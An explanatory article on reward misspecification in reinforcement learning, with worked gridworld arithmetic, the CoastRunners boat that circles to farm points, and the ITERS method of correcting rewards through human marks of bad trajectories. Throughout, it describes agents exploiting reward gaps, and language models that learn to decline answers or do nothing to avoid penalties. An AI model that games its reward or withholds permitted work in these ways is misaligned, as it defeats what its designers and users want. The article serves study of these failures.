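# Reward functions that ignore unwanted side behaviour, and their correction through human feedback

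## Reward functions that leave some behaviour out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. A designer writes a reward function, a formula that gives the reward for each situation and action, instead of telling the agent how to do its task. Training then pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour the formula rewards.

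Designers rarely include everything they care about in a reward function. A function that rewards a cleaning robot for removing dirt may have no term for noise or scratched furniture. Side behaviour is anything the agent does that the function neither rewards nor penalises. The specified reward, which research papers often call the proxy reward, is the function the designer wrote and the agent trains on. The true reward is the function that would express what the person wants. Outside experiments, nobody has written it down. Researchers usually write one themselves, hide it from the agent and use it to score the agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, does this with a hidden performance function.

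### A grid of six cells

A delivery robot moves on a grid with two rows and three columns. It starts in the bottom left cell and must reach the bottom right one. The cell between them is a flower bed, and the top row is plain path. The state is the cell where the robot stands, and an action is a move up, down, left or right. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run. For example, the robot could move right twice, through the flowers, or go around them by moving up, right twice and then down.

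Suppose the designer gives 10 points for arriving and subtracts 1 point for each step. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Going straight takes two steps, with rewards of −1 and −1 + 10 = 9, so its return is 8. The detour takes four steps and has a return of 6.

Most work also discounts later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

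so at γ = 0.9 the straight route is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 and the detour about 3.85. Discounting has two uses, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains. It favours arriving early: at γ = 0.99 a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. It also keeps the return finite when a run never ends, which matters for agents that go round in circles. One point per step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points at γ = 0.99, and that beats a one-off prize of 50.

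### One weight left at zero

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write the reward of a trajectory as a weighted sum of features, where a feature is something one can count or measure along the way. The grid needs three: φ₁ is 1 if the robot arrives and 0 otherwise, φ₂ is the number of steps, and φ₃ is the number of flower-bed cells the robot crosses. Say the garden's owner would gladly give up 5 points to keep the flowers. Leaving discounting aside, the two reward functions are

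true reward = 10φ₁ − 1φ₂ − 5φ₃

specified reward = 10φ₁ − 1φ₂ + 0φ₃

The designer got two weights exactly right and never thought of the third.

| Route | Steps | Flower-bed cells | Specified return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Detour | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

An agent that maximises the specified reward walks through the flowers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) defines a specified reward as misspecified when its best policy earns less true reward than the best policy for the true reward. Here the two policies earn 3 and 6, respectively. The two reward formulas differ by exactly −5φ₃. A correction term is a function added to the specified reward to close such a gap.

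A zero weight is not always a misspecification. If the flower bed were in the top row, the shortest route would miss it anyway, and both formulas would lead to the same behaviour. Whether an omission matters depends on the environment as well as the formula, so a designer who tests the robot only in gardens where the shortest route misses the flower bed will see nothing wrong.

### Why a missing penalty does not make the agent neutral

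An agent with no penalty for trampling flowers will trample them whenever doing so increases its reward, however slightly. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues write that an objective covering only one aspect of an environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and that an agent may then cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". In the table, the straight route scores 2 points higher, and it would still score higher if the penalty per step were a hundredth of a point.

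When a reward function leaves out a behaviour, the agent uses that behaviour as far as it helps with the terms the function includes. If mud in the flower bed slowed the robot down by three steps, the robot would avoid the flowers without any penalty for crossing them. Accidents of training would decide its route if crossing the bed made no difference to the step count. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average because they tend to push the world away from a status quo that may already reflect what people prefer.

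Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turn the argument into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes share a resource constraint, so lowering one allows another to rise. Every attribute the objective omits ends at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could lower it slightly, raise an included attribute, and score higher.

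Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content recommender with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being), whose squares may sum to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. An agent that maximises only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.07 each and leaves nothing for the others, for a total of about 14.1. In their own run, overall utility rises at first and then falls, so early training looks successful. The theorem depends on the attributes competing for the same resources, so it does not cover flowers that lie off the shortest route, because these do not compete with anything.

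In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) consider a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward. Leaving the kitchen out of the specified reward is safe, in the sense that no change of policy can raise the specified return while lowering the true one. Leaving out the bedroom as well is not safe, because cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true scores are 1 and 2. Their rough guide is that the omitted items together should matter no more than any single item that remains. Few real tasks come close to meeting this condition. They also prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, this kind of safety is possible only when one of the two reward functions is constant, and a constant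 reward function is useless as a training target.

That standard is demanding, though, because a reward fails it if a bad change of policy exists anywhere, even one that a given training run may never make. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine deliberately wrong rewards across four environments, and Skalse and colleagues count five that led to reward hacking, meaning that optimising the specified reward produced poor results by the true one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, the usual way of training language models on rewards, and sorts reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial. An error on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces has next to no effect. An error that gives a mediocre output too little reward can speed up training, because the policy may otherwise get stuck on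 a mediocre output that was likely from the start, long before it finds the best one. The proofs cover a simplified setting with a single prompt, but the damage seems likely to depend on the starting policy and the learning algorithm in other settings too.

It offers little reassurance about missing penalties. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues equate Shang's harmful errors with rewards that are too high, and a missing penalty makes the reward too high wherever the side behaviour occurs. The flower bed example also has the other bad property, because a robot that moves at random finds the two-step route far more often than the four-step one.

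### Waste, damage and the task undone

The consequences of leaving a behaviour out of the reward function vary greatly. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies negative side effects, the undesired effects that an agent's model and reward leave out, by seven properties. Two of these, how severe the effect is and whether it stops the agent from completing its task, are enough to distinguish the cases that matter here.

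Sometimes the side behaviour is harmless but wasteful. If the grid has no step penalty and the return is undiscounted, the robot earns 10 points whether it arrives after 2 steps or 200, and nothing in its reward discourages pacing up and down the path first. It still makes the delivery, but uses extra time and battery power. Discounting prevents this kind of waste without anyone having to specify it, since even a two-step delay lowers the return in Murphy's figures.

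In other cases, the agent completes its task but also produces unwanted side behaviour, as in the flower bed example. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) simulate a shared kitchen in which the agent loses a point for every action. The agent takes what it needs for a salad from the fridge and finishes its meal, but leaves the fridge door open because shutting it would lose another point and earn no reward. The remaining ingredients spoil, and the next agent cannot make anything. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider effects like this hard to identify at design time. A designer who checks only whether the agent completes its task would miss them.

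The side behaviour can also replace the task. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that turns on the spot in a small grid and never reaches the goal. The best-known case is the boat-racing agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained it on CoastRunners, a video game in which most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing performance well enough.

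The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players' scores, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

The feature with weight zero was a desirable one here, finishing the race, whereas in the garden it was a harmful one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the first case reward hacking and the second a negative side effect, but the arithmetic is much the same. Circling scored higher than racing on the feature that did have weight, because a small reward that an agent can collect indefinitely eventually adds up to more than a large one it can collect only once.

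### Judging behaviour instead of pricing it

Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could have seen that something was wrong. OpenAI commented that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have kept the agent from going in circles. Gajcin and colleagues illustrate the general point with a self-driving car: it is hard to define a complete reward for driving, but everyone can see that a car accelerating past acceptable limits is misbehaving.

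Writing a reward function requires different knowledge from judging a trajectory. The designer has to think of every relevant feature in advance, find a way to measure it, and weigh it against all the others, for situations that have not arisen yet. Amodei and colleagues doubt that this is feasible even for the ways a robot might damage a single room. A person judging a trajectory only has to look at one thing that has already happened. Training also makes the forgotten feature easier to notice, because an agent that gains from a behaviour the reward function ignores tends to do a lot of it, often making it the most conspicuous thing in the recording.

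Feedback from people can take several forms:

- Marking a bad trajectory: the person watches a run and flags the stretch where the agent misbehaves.
- Approving an action: the person answers yes or no to one action in one state.
- Correcting an action: the person names the action the agent should have taken instead.
- Demonstrating: the person does the task, and the algorithm learns from the example.
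- Comparing two trajectories: the person watches two runs and picks the better one.

These kinds of feedback require different things from the person. Approving or correcting single actions requires knowing the right move in each state. Gajcin and colleagues doubt that people know this in tasks such as driving, where one small change of speed is hard to judge but a steady increase over several seconds is easy. A demonstration requires someone who can do the task. Comparisons require only an opinion, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that learning a whole reward from them usually takes a large and expensive set. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that people's feedback can also be biased or late. Many experiments avoid the expense by simulating feedback with a program that applies a rule or the true reward. This makes the results easy to reproduce but leaves out most of the difficulty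 of learning from people.

Recognition is also limited because someone who flags the trampled flowers says that the trajectory was bad, but not how bad. In the six-cell garden this hardly matters. Any penalty above 2 points makes the detour the better route, so a learned penalty of 3 or 9 gives the same behaviour as the true penalty of 5. But if the top row is walled off and the robot can stand still for a return of 0, the size of the penalty matters. Under the true reward, the robot should still cross the bed, for a return of 3. With a learned penalty of 9, crossing returns −1, so the robot stays where it is and never delivers anything.

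## Why the agent in the grid turns on the spot

The agent that Gajcin and colleagues describe moves in a five-by-five grid. It observes its own coordinates, the coordinates of the goal and the direction it is facing. Its only actions are stepping forward one cell and turning 90 degrees clockwise. An episode, meaning one run of the task, ends when the agent reaches the goal or uses up a maximum number of steps. The specified reward function gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 point for each step forward, but subtracts nothing for turning.

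After training on this reward, the agent only turns, returning to its starting direction every four turns. Gajcin and colleagues attributed this to "Not penalizing turns" and corrected the agent by marking runs of four turns as bad. But the behaviour follows from simple arithmetic, which also yields several repairs that need no human feedback.

### Eight paid steps against fifty free turns

Put the agent in the bottom left corner, facing up, with the goal in the top right corner. The shortest trip is four steps up, one turn and four steps to the right. Assume that an episode lasts at most 50 steps, that the last step costs a point like any other, and that there is no discounting. The trip then returns

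8 × (−1) + 0 + 1 = −7

and turning for the whole episode returns 50 × 0 = 0.

No other policy gets a return above 0. A run that reaches the goal from this corner takes at least eight forward steps, so its return is at most −7. A run that never reaches the goal gets only rewards of 0 and −1, so its return is at most 0. Turning is therefore the best policy for the specified reward, and a learning algorithm that finds it has worked correctly. Longer training or a larger neural network would only make the turning more reliable.

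The training curve would also look like successful learning. An untrained agent that chooses between its two actions at random moves forward on about 25 of 50 steps, so its return is about −25 if it misses the goal. As it learns to turn, its return rises towards 0.

Moving the goal closer hardly helps. A trip of d forward steps returns 1 − d, which is −1 from two steps away and 0 from one step away. Even next to the goal, the agent has no reason to prefer arriving, because the goal reward and the penalty for the last step cancel out. The result changes slightly if the goal step gives +1 instead of the step penalty. Every trip then returns one point more, so the corner-to-corner trip returns −6, a two-step trip ties with turning at 0, and an agent one step away gains a point by arriving. From three or more steps away, it still turns.

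The agent in the grid turns on the spot because turning earns nothing, while everything else it could do loses points. This differs from the boat in OpenAI's racing game, which circled because circling earned points. The agent keeps turning only if the trip loses more points than the goal gives and the agent can pass the time without losing any. Changing either condition can fix the behaviour.

### How much a turn has to cost

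Suppose each turn costs c points. The trip includes one turn, so its return falls to −7 − c, while 50 turns return −50c. The trip is better when

−7 − c > −50c

49c > 7

c > 7/49 ≈ 0.143

With a penalty of 0.1, the trip returns −7.1 and turning returns −5, so the agent keeps turning. With a penalty of 0.2, the returns are −7.2 and −10, so the agent walks to the goal. If the goal step gives a reward of +1 instead of the step cost, the threshold is slightly lower, at 6/49 or about 0.122.

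For a trip of d forward steps and k turns, in an episode of at most T steps, going to the goal returns 1 − d − kc and turning throughout returns −Tc. The penalty therefore has to satisfy

c > (d − 1) / (T − k)

| Forward steps (d) | Turns (k) | Step limit (T) | Penalty per turn must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 50 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 3 | 50 | 0.149 |
| 5 | 1 | 50 | 0.082 |
| 8 | 1 | 100 | 0.071 |
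| 8 | 1 | 20 | 0.368 |

The row with three turns is for an agent that starts in the same corner facing right. It walks along the bottom edge and then has to face up, which takes three turns because it can only turn clockwise.

The step limit matters as much as the distance. Doubling it roughly halves the penalty needed to stop the turning, because an agent that turns for the whole episode is penalised for twice as many turns. If a designer settled on a penalty of 0.2 and then cut episodes from 50 steps to 20 to save computing time, the turning would return even though the reward function was the same.

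Tests can also miss a penalty that is slightly too small. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent walks to any goal up to five forward steps away but turns on the spot if the goal is farther, so tests that use only nearby goals would all succeed.

A penalty of 1 point for a turn, the same as for a step, works for every distance and every step limit that leaves time to reach the goal. The trip has to fit within the episode, so T − k is at least d and the threshold is always below 1. With this penalty, the agent loses a point for each action until it arrives, so the shortest trip scores highest.

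The goal reward plays almost no part in this repair. Even with no reward at the goal, a penalty of 0.2 would still send the agent there, since the trip would return −8.2 against −10 for turning. The agent benefits from arriving because that ends the episode and stops the penalties. The repair therefore depends on the agent having no other unpenalised action. If the designer added a "wait" action and forgot to penalise it, 50 waits would return 0, and no penalty on turns, however large, would get the agent moving.

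Penalties can also be too large. If an agent loses a point for walking into a wall, as it does for any other step, it can avoid turning by pushing against a wall for 50 steps, for a return of −50. This is higher than the return from the trip once the penalty for a turn exceeds 43 points. The usable range for this starting position is therefore wide, from about 0.143 to 43 points.

Other tasks leave much less room for error in setting the penalty. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports experiments on Ant-Circle, a simulated robot task with a constraint on the robot's behaviour. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the trained policies earned high rewards but broke the constraint by a wide margin. With a coefficient of 5, they kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward. Setting several penalties by hand is harder still. In a navigation task from *Direct Behavior Specification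 via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent ignored the extra requirements when their weights were too low and failed to focus on reaching its goal when they were too high. With three requirements, the researchers trained agents on 343 combinations of weights, and none of the resulting policies both performed well and met all three.

### Other simple repairs

The table compares a penalty on turns with the other obvious changes, again for the corner-to-corner trip with a limit of 50 steps. The middle column is for an agent that turns ten full circles before it sets off, the most it can complete and still arrive in time. Returns are undiscounted except where the table gives a discount factor γ.

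| Reward | Direct trip (9 steps) | Ten circles, then the trip (49 steps) | Turning throughout (50 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Turns cost 0.1 | −7.1 | −11.1 | −5 |
| Turns cost 0.2 | −7.2 | −15.2 | −10 |
| Goal pays 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No step cost | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| As written, γ = 0.99 | −6.76 | −4.53 | 0 |
| Goal pays 10, γ = 0.99 | 1.54 | 1.03 | 0 |
| No step cost, γ = 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0 |
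| MiniGrid's standard reward | 0.838 | 0.118 | 0 |

A larger goal reward stops the endless turning once it exceeds the number of forward steps to the goal, which is never more than 8 in this grid. The right size depends on the map. In a grid of 20 by 20 cells, the longest trip takes 38 steps, and a reward of 10 would leave the agent turning whenever the goal was more than 10 steps away. Even when the reward is large enough, turns still carry no penalty, so the direct trip earns the same undiscounted reward as one that starts with ten circles on the spot.

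Removing the step penalty has a similar effect. The agent now gets a return of 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it fails, whatever the size of the grid. But more behaviours now earn the same return, because walking back and forth goes unpenalised, as turning already did. Learning also becomes harder, because the agent gets no information from its reward until it reaches the goal by chance. That is unlikely to be a problem with 25 cells, but in longer tasks, such as finding a key and then unlocking a door, an agent that explores at random may never reach the reward within a feasible amount of training (Wang, Tang and colleagues, *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, 2026).

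Discounting alone does not stop the agent from turning on the spot. Turning returns 0 at any discount factor, and the trip always has a negative return because its first step loses a full point immediately. If the agent must make the trip, discounting even favours delaying it, since later penalties count for less. In the table, circling first improves the return from −6.76 to −4.53.

Discounting breaks the ties, as it did for the delivery robot, if another repair makes the trip worth taking. With γ = 0.99 and no step cost, the direct trip returns 0.92, one extra circle lowers that to 0.89, and ten circles lower it to 0.62. But stronger discounting can undo other repairs, because the goal reward comes at the end of the trip while the step costs begin at once. At γ = 0.9, a goal reward of 10 is no longer enough, and the designer would need about 12.7. The turn penalty also has to rise, from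 0.143 without discounting to about 0.18 at γ = 0.99 and 0.54 at γ = 0.9, so the penalty of 0.2 that worked above would fail at γ = 0.9. The designer therefore needs to know the learning algorithm's discount factor before choosing the penalty.

MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds that many researchers use, has a standard reward that avoids the whole problem. The documentation page for its simplest environment, Farama Foundation's *Empty*, gives it as

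reward for success = 1 − 0.9 × (steps used / step limit)

and 0 for failure. Turns count as steps. With a limit of 50, the direct trip earns 0.838, and each wasted step takes off 0.018. An agent that arrives on the very last step still earns 0.1, which is more than it would get for failing. The charge for time comes out of the prize and can never exceed it. In the turning grid the agent pays for its steps whether or not it arrives, and the bill for a long trip is several times the prize.

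The penalty for wasted steps can be very small. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives a worked example in a MiniGrid environment with a limit of 640 steps. An agent that takes 18 steps earns 0.9747, and one that takes 28 earns 0.9606, so ten wasted steps reduce the reward by about 0.014. Larger MiniGrid environments have higher limits, as *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, so each wasted step reduces the reward by less. Endless turning is never the best policy under this formula, but an agent that has learned to reach the goal gains little by dropping a few needless turns.

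Potential-based shaping, the best-known safe way to reward progress towards the goal, would not solve this problem. It gives each state s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Wang and colleagues use it as a theoretical contrast to their own reward functions because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That guarantee is normally useful, but here the optimal policy needs to change.

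Suppose the potential is minus the number of forward steps left to the goal. At γ = 0.99, an agent eight steps away then receives 0.99 × (−8) − (−8) = 0.08 points for every turn. Fifty turns give a return of about 3.16, compared with about 1.24 for the trip. Unlike shaping with a potential, a plain bonus for each forward step can change the policy, but the agent can then earn points by walking without reaching the goal.

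### The same trade in language-model agents

The grid has only two actions and a few numbers, so a designer could find the fault with pencil and paper. Researchers training language models to carry out tasks have recently encountered both parts of this fault. A reward based only on the outcome leaves out how the model behaves along the way, and a penalty for bad behaviour can make doing nothing the best choice.

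In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language models on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules that do not affect whether the task succeeds. For example, the agent must check a precondition before acting, and it must not repeat a request that has just been refused. Models trained on outcomes alone learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Their reward did not penalize breaking the rules, just as the reward in the grid did not penalize turning.

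Li and Shi's remedy keeps the outcome reward and adds a program that checks each action. The program subtracts points for an action that breaks a rule and adds points for one that fulfils an obligation. They also gave the models a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour, so that the added points had something to reinforce. With this combination, violations fell to near zero while task success stayed high.

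They then moved to TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the agent types real commands into a computer's command line, and where a harmful action might be deleting files or dropping a database. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters five times under each reward:

| | Outcome reward and penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |
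| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The agent with the penalty took about three times as many productive actions, so it was clearly not idle. The difference in success rates is within the variation between training runs, but both rates are close to zero. A model that fails nine tasks in ten cannot do much worse, so the result is good evidence that the penalty reduces harm but weak evidence that a more capable agent could follow the rules without completing fewer tasks. Li and Shi acknowledge this limitation.

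Li and Shi tested a penalty on its own in a different task, proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A model with 30 billion parameters lost points for each step that produced an error and got no reward for finishing the proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. Also giving points for progress rescued one run completely, but the other two still collapsed. Results vary a lot at this scale, and Li and Shi rely only on which rewards avoided collapse, not on the exact success rates.

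In the turning grid, a penalty without a goal reward would have worked, as the figures of −8.2 and −10 showed, because the agent must act at every time step and can only end the penalties by reaching the goal. A language model can avoid the penalty by making no attempt, just as an agent could by choosing the unpenalised "wait" action. An agent can satisfy a rule against unproductive steps by taking no steps, which is why Li and Shi advise designers to penalise specific bad actions and never a mere lack of progress.

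That advice is sensible for an agent that can stop without being penalised, but a penalty similar to the turn penalty has worked for language models that get stuck in loops. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, with a limit of 50 steps. Models in this environment often repeat a failed action, or go back and forth between the fridge and the microwave, until the steps run out. Dupty and colleagues subtracted one fortieth of the success reward whenever an action led to an observation the agent had already seen in that episode. Repetitive actions made up 11.5 percent of the total, compared with 45.3 percent for a strong existing training method. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the same penalty reduced the share only slightly, from 43.3 to 40.8 percent.

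Those two agents also differed in their training algorithm, so a second comparison gives better evidence of the penalty's effect. Dupty and colleagues trained two otherwise identical agents for 100 training steps, one with the penalty and one without. On household scenes from training, the agent with the penalty repeated observations in 37.0 percent of steps, compared with 59.3 percent for the other agent. It also found the object it was looking for in 87.5 percent of episodes, compared with 76.6 percent.

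The same rule would penalise the turning agent, whose observations repeat from the fourth turn onwards. The agent would incur the penalty on 47 of its 50 turns, while the direct trip repeats no observations. But the penalty would have to exceed 7/47, or about 0.149, of the goal reward, which is six times the fraction that Dupty and colleagues used. Their penalty could be this small because looping was never the best policy in ALFWorld. The agent was rewarded for success and not for looping, so the penalty only had to help it learn what the reward already favoured.

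A reward can therefore have the right best policy and still produce an agent that does nothing useful. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give an extreme case. They trained language models to answer factual questions for +1 if right, −λ if wrong and 0 for declining to answer. If a model has probability q of being right, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, which is positive when

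q > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 4, for example, the model should answer whenever it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. Declining, like turning, carries no penalty, but it is clearly worse than answering on questions the model is very likely to answer correctly.

The models learned to decline anyway. On 500 held-out questions of the kind they answered well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training updates in all three runs. When Che and colleagues forced the models to answer, the models were still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. The training mix also contained hard questions, on which answering lost points, and the tendency to decline those spread to the easy ones. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions kept the median at 1.000. Once a model almost never answers, training has almost no rewarded answers to reinforce. The usual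 safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the original model, weakens at the same rate and does not reverse the change.

In a single run with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse again came within ten updates. The model declined almost every question for roughly 6,000 more updates, then began to answer again. The theory of Che and colleagues predicts that the average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse, as wrong answers disappear along with right ones. The turning agent's return similarly climbs to 0 as it stops pursuing the goal.

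## Correcting the turning agent by marking bad trajectories

A penalty on turns would make the agent walk to the goal, but the designer would have to think of it beforehand. Gajcin and colleagues' method, ITERS (Iterative Reward Shaping), is for someone who has not thought of it but can see that the agent is spinning. This person marks bad stretches of behaviour, and ITERS learns a correction term from the marks and adds it to the specified reward.

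### How one round works

ITERS alternates between training the agent and asking a user about it. In the grid, one round goes as follows.

1. The agent trains for 20,000 steps. It is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return each available action will lead to, although ITERS would also work with other learning algorithms. In the first round, the agent trains on the specified reward alone.
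2. ITERS runs the agent and shows the user the ten trajectories with the highest return under the current reward. An agent that profits from a gap in its reward function will usually do so in its best-scoring runs, so these are sensible ones to show.
3. The user marks the start and end of a stretch where the agent misbehaves and explains the mark. The explanation can point to a feature of the state (such as a car's speed), point to the actions, or state a rule, for example that the car changed speed more than a certain number of times.
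4. ITERS generates 10,000 variations of the marked stretch. It keeps whatever the explanation refers to and randomises everything else.
5. A second neural network learns to predict, from a stretch of behaviour, in how many rounds the user has marked behaviour like it.
6. The agent resumes training. Its reward now includes the second network's prediction, multiplied by a weight λ.

The rounds continue until the user is satisfied or a limit is reached. In the grid, the limit was 50 rounds, or a million training steps.

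The explanation saves the user a lot of work. Without it, a mark on the spinning agent would cover only four turns in one cell, with the goal in one place. Once the user points to the four turning actions, ITERS generates examples of four turns all over the grid, with the goal anywhere, so one mark covers spinning in all 25 cells. The randomisation is crude, because the agent in a generated example can jump from cell to cell while it turns. Gajcin and colleagues hope to generate more realistic examples in future.

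A single mark does not show how bad the behaviour was, so the method counts the marks. If the user marks spinning in three different rounds, the network learns to predict 3 for it, and the penalty is three times as large as after one mark. The penalty keeps growing until the behaviour stops, so nobody has to choose its size in advance.

This works well when the bad behaviour is never worth accepting, but less well when it sometimes is. If the delivery robot's only route runs through the flower bed, a user who marks every trampled flower will keep raising the penalty until the robot stays where it is. To avoid this, the user would have to notice that there is no other route and leave those runs unmarked.

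### The sign in the formula

Gajcin and colleagues give the reward at time t as

rₜ = R_env(sₜ, aₜ) + λ R_s(recent states and actions)

where R_env is the specified reward and R_s is the second network's prediction. R_s estimates a number of marks, which cannot be negative, and every λ in the experiments is positive. The formula as printed would therefore reward the agent for behaviour the user dislikes, and more with every mark. Gajcin and colleagues describe the extra term as a penalty that grows with the number of marks, so the plus sign must be a slip, or the network's output must have its sign reversed somewhere in the code. The version that matches their description is

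rₜ = R_env(sₜ, aₜ) − λ R_s(recent states and actions)

### How many marks the spinning agent needs

The trip from corner to corner returns −7, and turning for a whole 50-step episode returns 0. Suppose the network learns the marked pattern perfectly, so that the penalty starts with the fourth turn in a row. An agent that turns throughout then incurs it on 47 of its 50 turns. After m marks, turning returns

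−47 × λ × m

With λ = 0.1, one mark deducts 4.7 points from the spinning agent, which is not enough to make the trip better. Two marks deduct 9.4 points, which is enough. Discounting at γ = 0.99 does not change this result, because two marks then deduct about 7.3 points, while making the trip loses about 6.8.

With λ = 0.1, Gajcin and colleagues report an average of 3 marks over the 50 rounds. They do not state the step limit, so the 50 steps are an assumption, but the two numbers are close. One would expect a small excess, because the agent may need more than one round to unlearn spinning once the penalty is large enough, and the user will mark it again in the meantime.

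The results for the other values of λ match the arithmetic less closely. Gajcin and colleagues averaged three runs with different random seeds for each value. They compared each run with an agent trained directly on the true reward, which they wrote down for the comparison.

| λ | Marks needed by the arithmetic | Reported result within 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15 | Did not match the true-reward agent |
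| 0.05 | 3 | Did not match the true-reward agent |
| 0.1 | 2 | Matched it, and the fastest of the four |
| 0.2 | 1 | Slower than 0.1 |

The user marks at most one stretch per round, so even λ = 0.01 leaves enough rounds for 15 marks. At exactly 15 marks, the trip is better than turning by only 0.05 points, which a deep Q-network is unlikely to pick up. But the user should keep marking for as long as the agent keeps turning, so the difference should grow. One possible explanation is that the marks stopped early. The simulated user objects only to four turns in a row, so an agent that wastes its time in some other way receives no marks.

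The result for λ = 0.2 surprised Gajcin and colleagues too. They suggest that a strong correction can discourage good behaviour because every action then brings a large penalty. Their training data make this plausible. The second network needs examples of unmarked behaviour, labelled 0, to learn what not to penalise. ITERS takes these from an agent fully trained on the specified reward. In the grid, that agent only turns. When the user marks four turns, ITERS looks for matching stretches among its earlier examples and raises their labels as well. That leaves few or no examples labelled 0, and none of an agent walking. A network could therefore fit the data almost perfectly by predicting 1 for everything, which would penalise every action.

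A uniform penalty would still favour the trip, though. With an extra penalty of 0.2 points per action, the nine-step trip returns −8.8 and turning returns −10. This is hard for the agent to learn because stepping forward still earns exactly 1 point less than turning, as before the correction. The agent gets no signal that turning is the problem until it happens to reach the goal and the penalties stop. Doubling λ makes the penalties larger without adding such a signal, and large penalties can make a deep Q-network's estimates less stable. This is only a likely explanation, and with three runs per value, the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 could also be chance.

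### Lane changes and deliveries

Gajcin and colleagues ran the same procedure on two larger tasks. In the highway task, the agent drives on a four-lane road among other vehicles. It is rewarded for avoiding them and keeping to a safe speed, but the reward has no term for changing lanes. In the inventory task, each episode lasts 14 days. The agent decides each day how much stock to buy, then sells to customers, who want about 30 items a day on average. Its reward includes sales, purchase costs and a penalty for running short, but not the cost of deliveries.

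| | Grid | Highway | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the reward | Turns | Lane changes | Delivery cost |
| Simulated user marks | Four turns in a row | More than two lane changes in five steps | More than five orders in seven days |
| Explanation | The four turning actions | The car's y coordinate, which changes with the lane | A rule that the number of orders exceeds five |
| Training steps per round | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
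| Rounds | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Values of λ tried | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Best λ | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average marks at the best λ | 3 | 123.33 | 4.34 |

In the inventory task, the corrected agent matched the agent trained on the true reward within 30 rounds for every value of λ except 0.01, and did so sooner with larger values. Even with 0.01, it outperformed the uncorrected agent. On the highway, only λ = 2 reduced lane changes to the level of the true-reward agent. Gajcin and colleagues plot lane changes for this task instead of the true return because the agents' returns were too close to tell apart. So the highway result shows that the agent changed lanes less often, but gives little evidence of how well it drove otherwise.

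The highway task needed about 40 times as many marks as the grid task. Gajcin and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the unwanted behaviour and to the continuous state, which makes it harder to generalise between examples. Spinning always looks the same, but three or more lane changes can be arranged within five steps in 16 different ways, not counting which lanes the car moves between.

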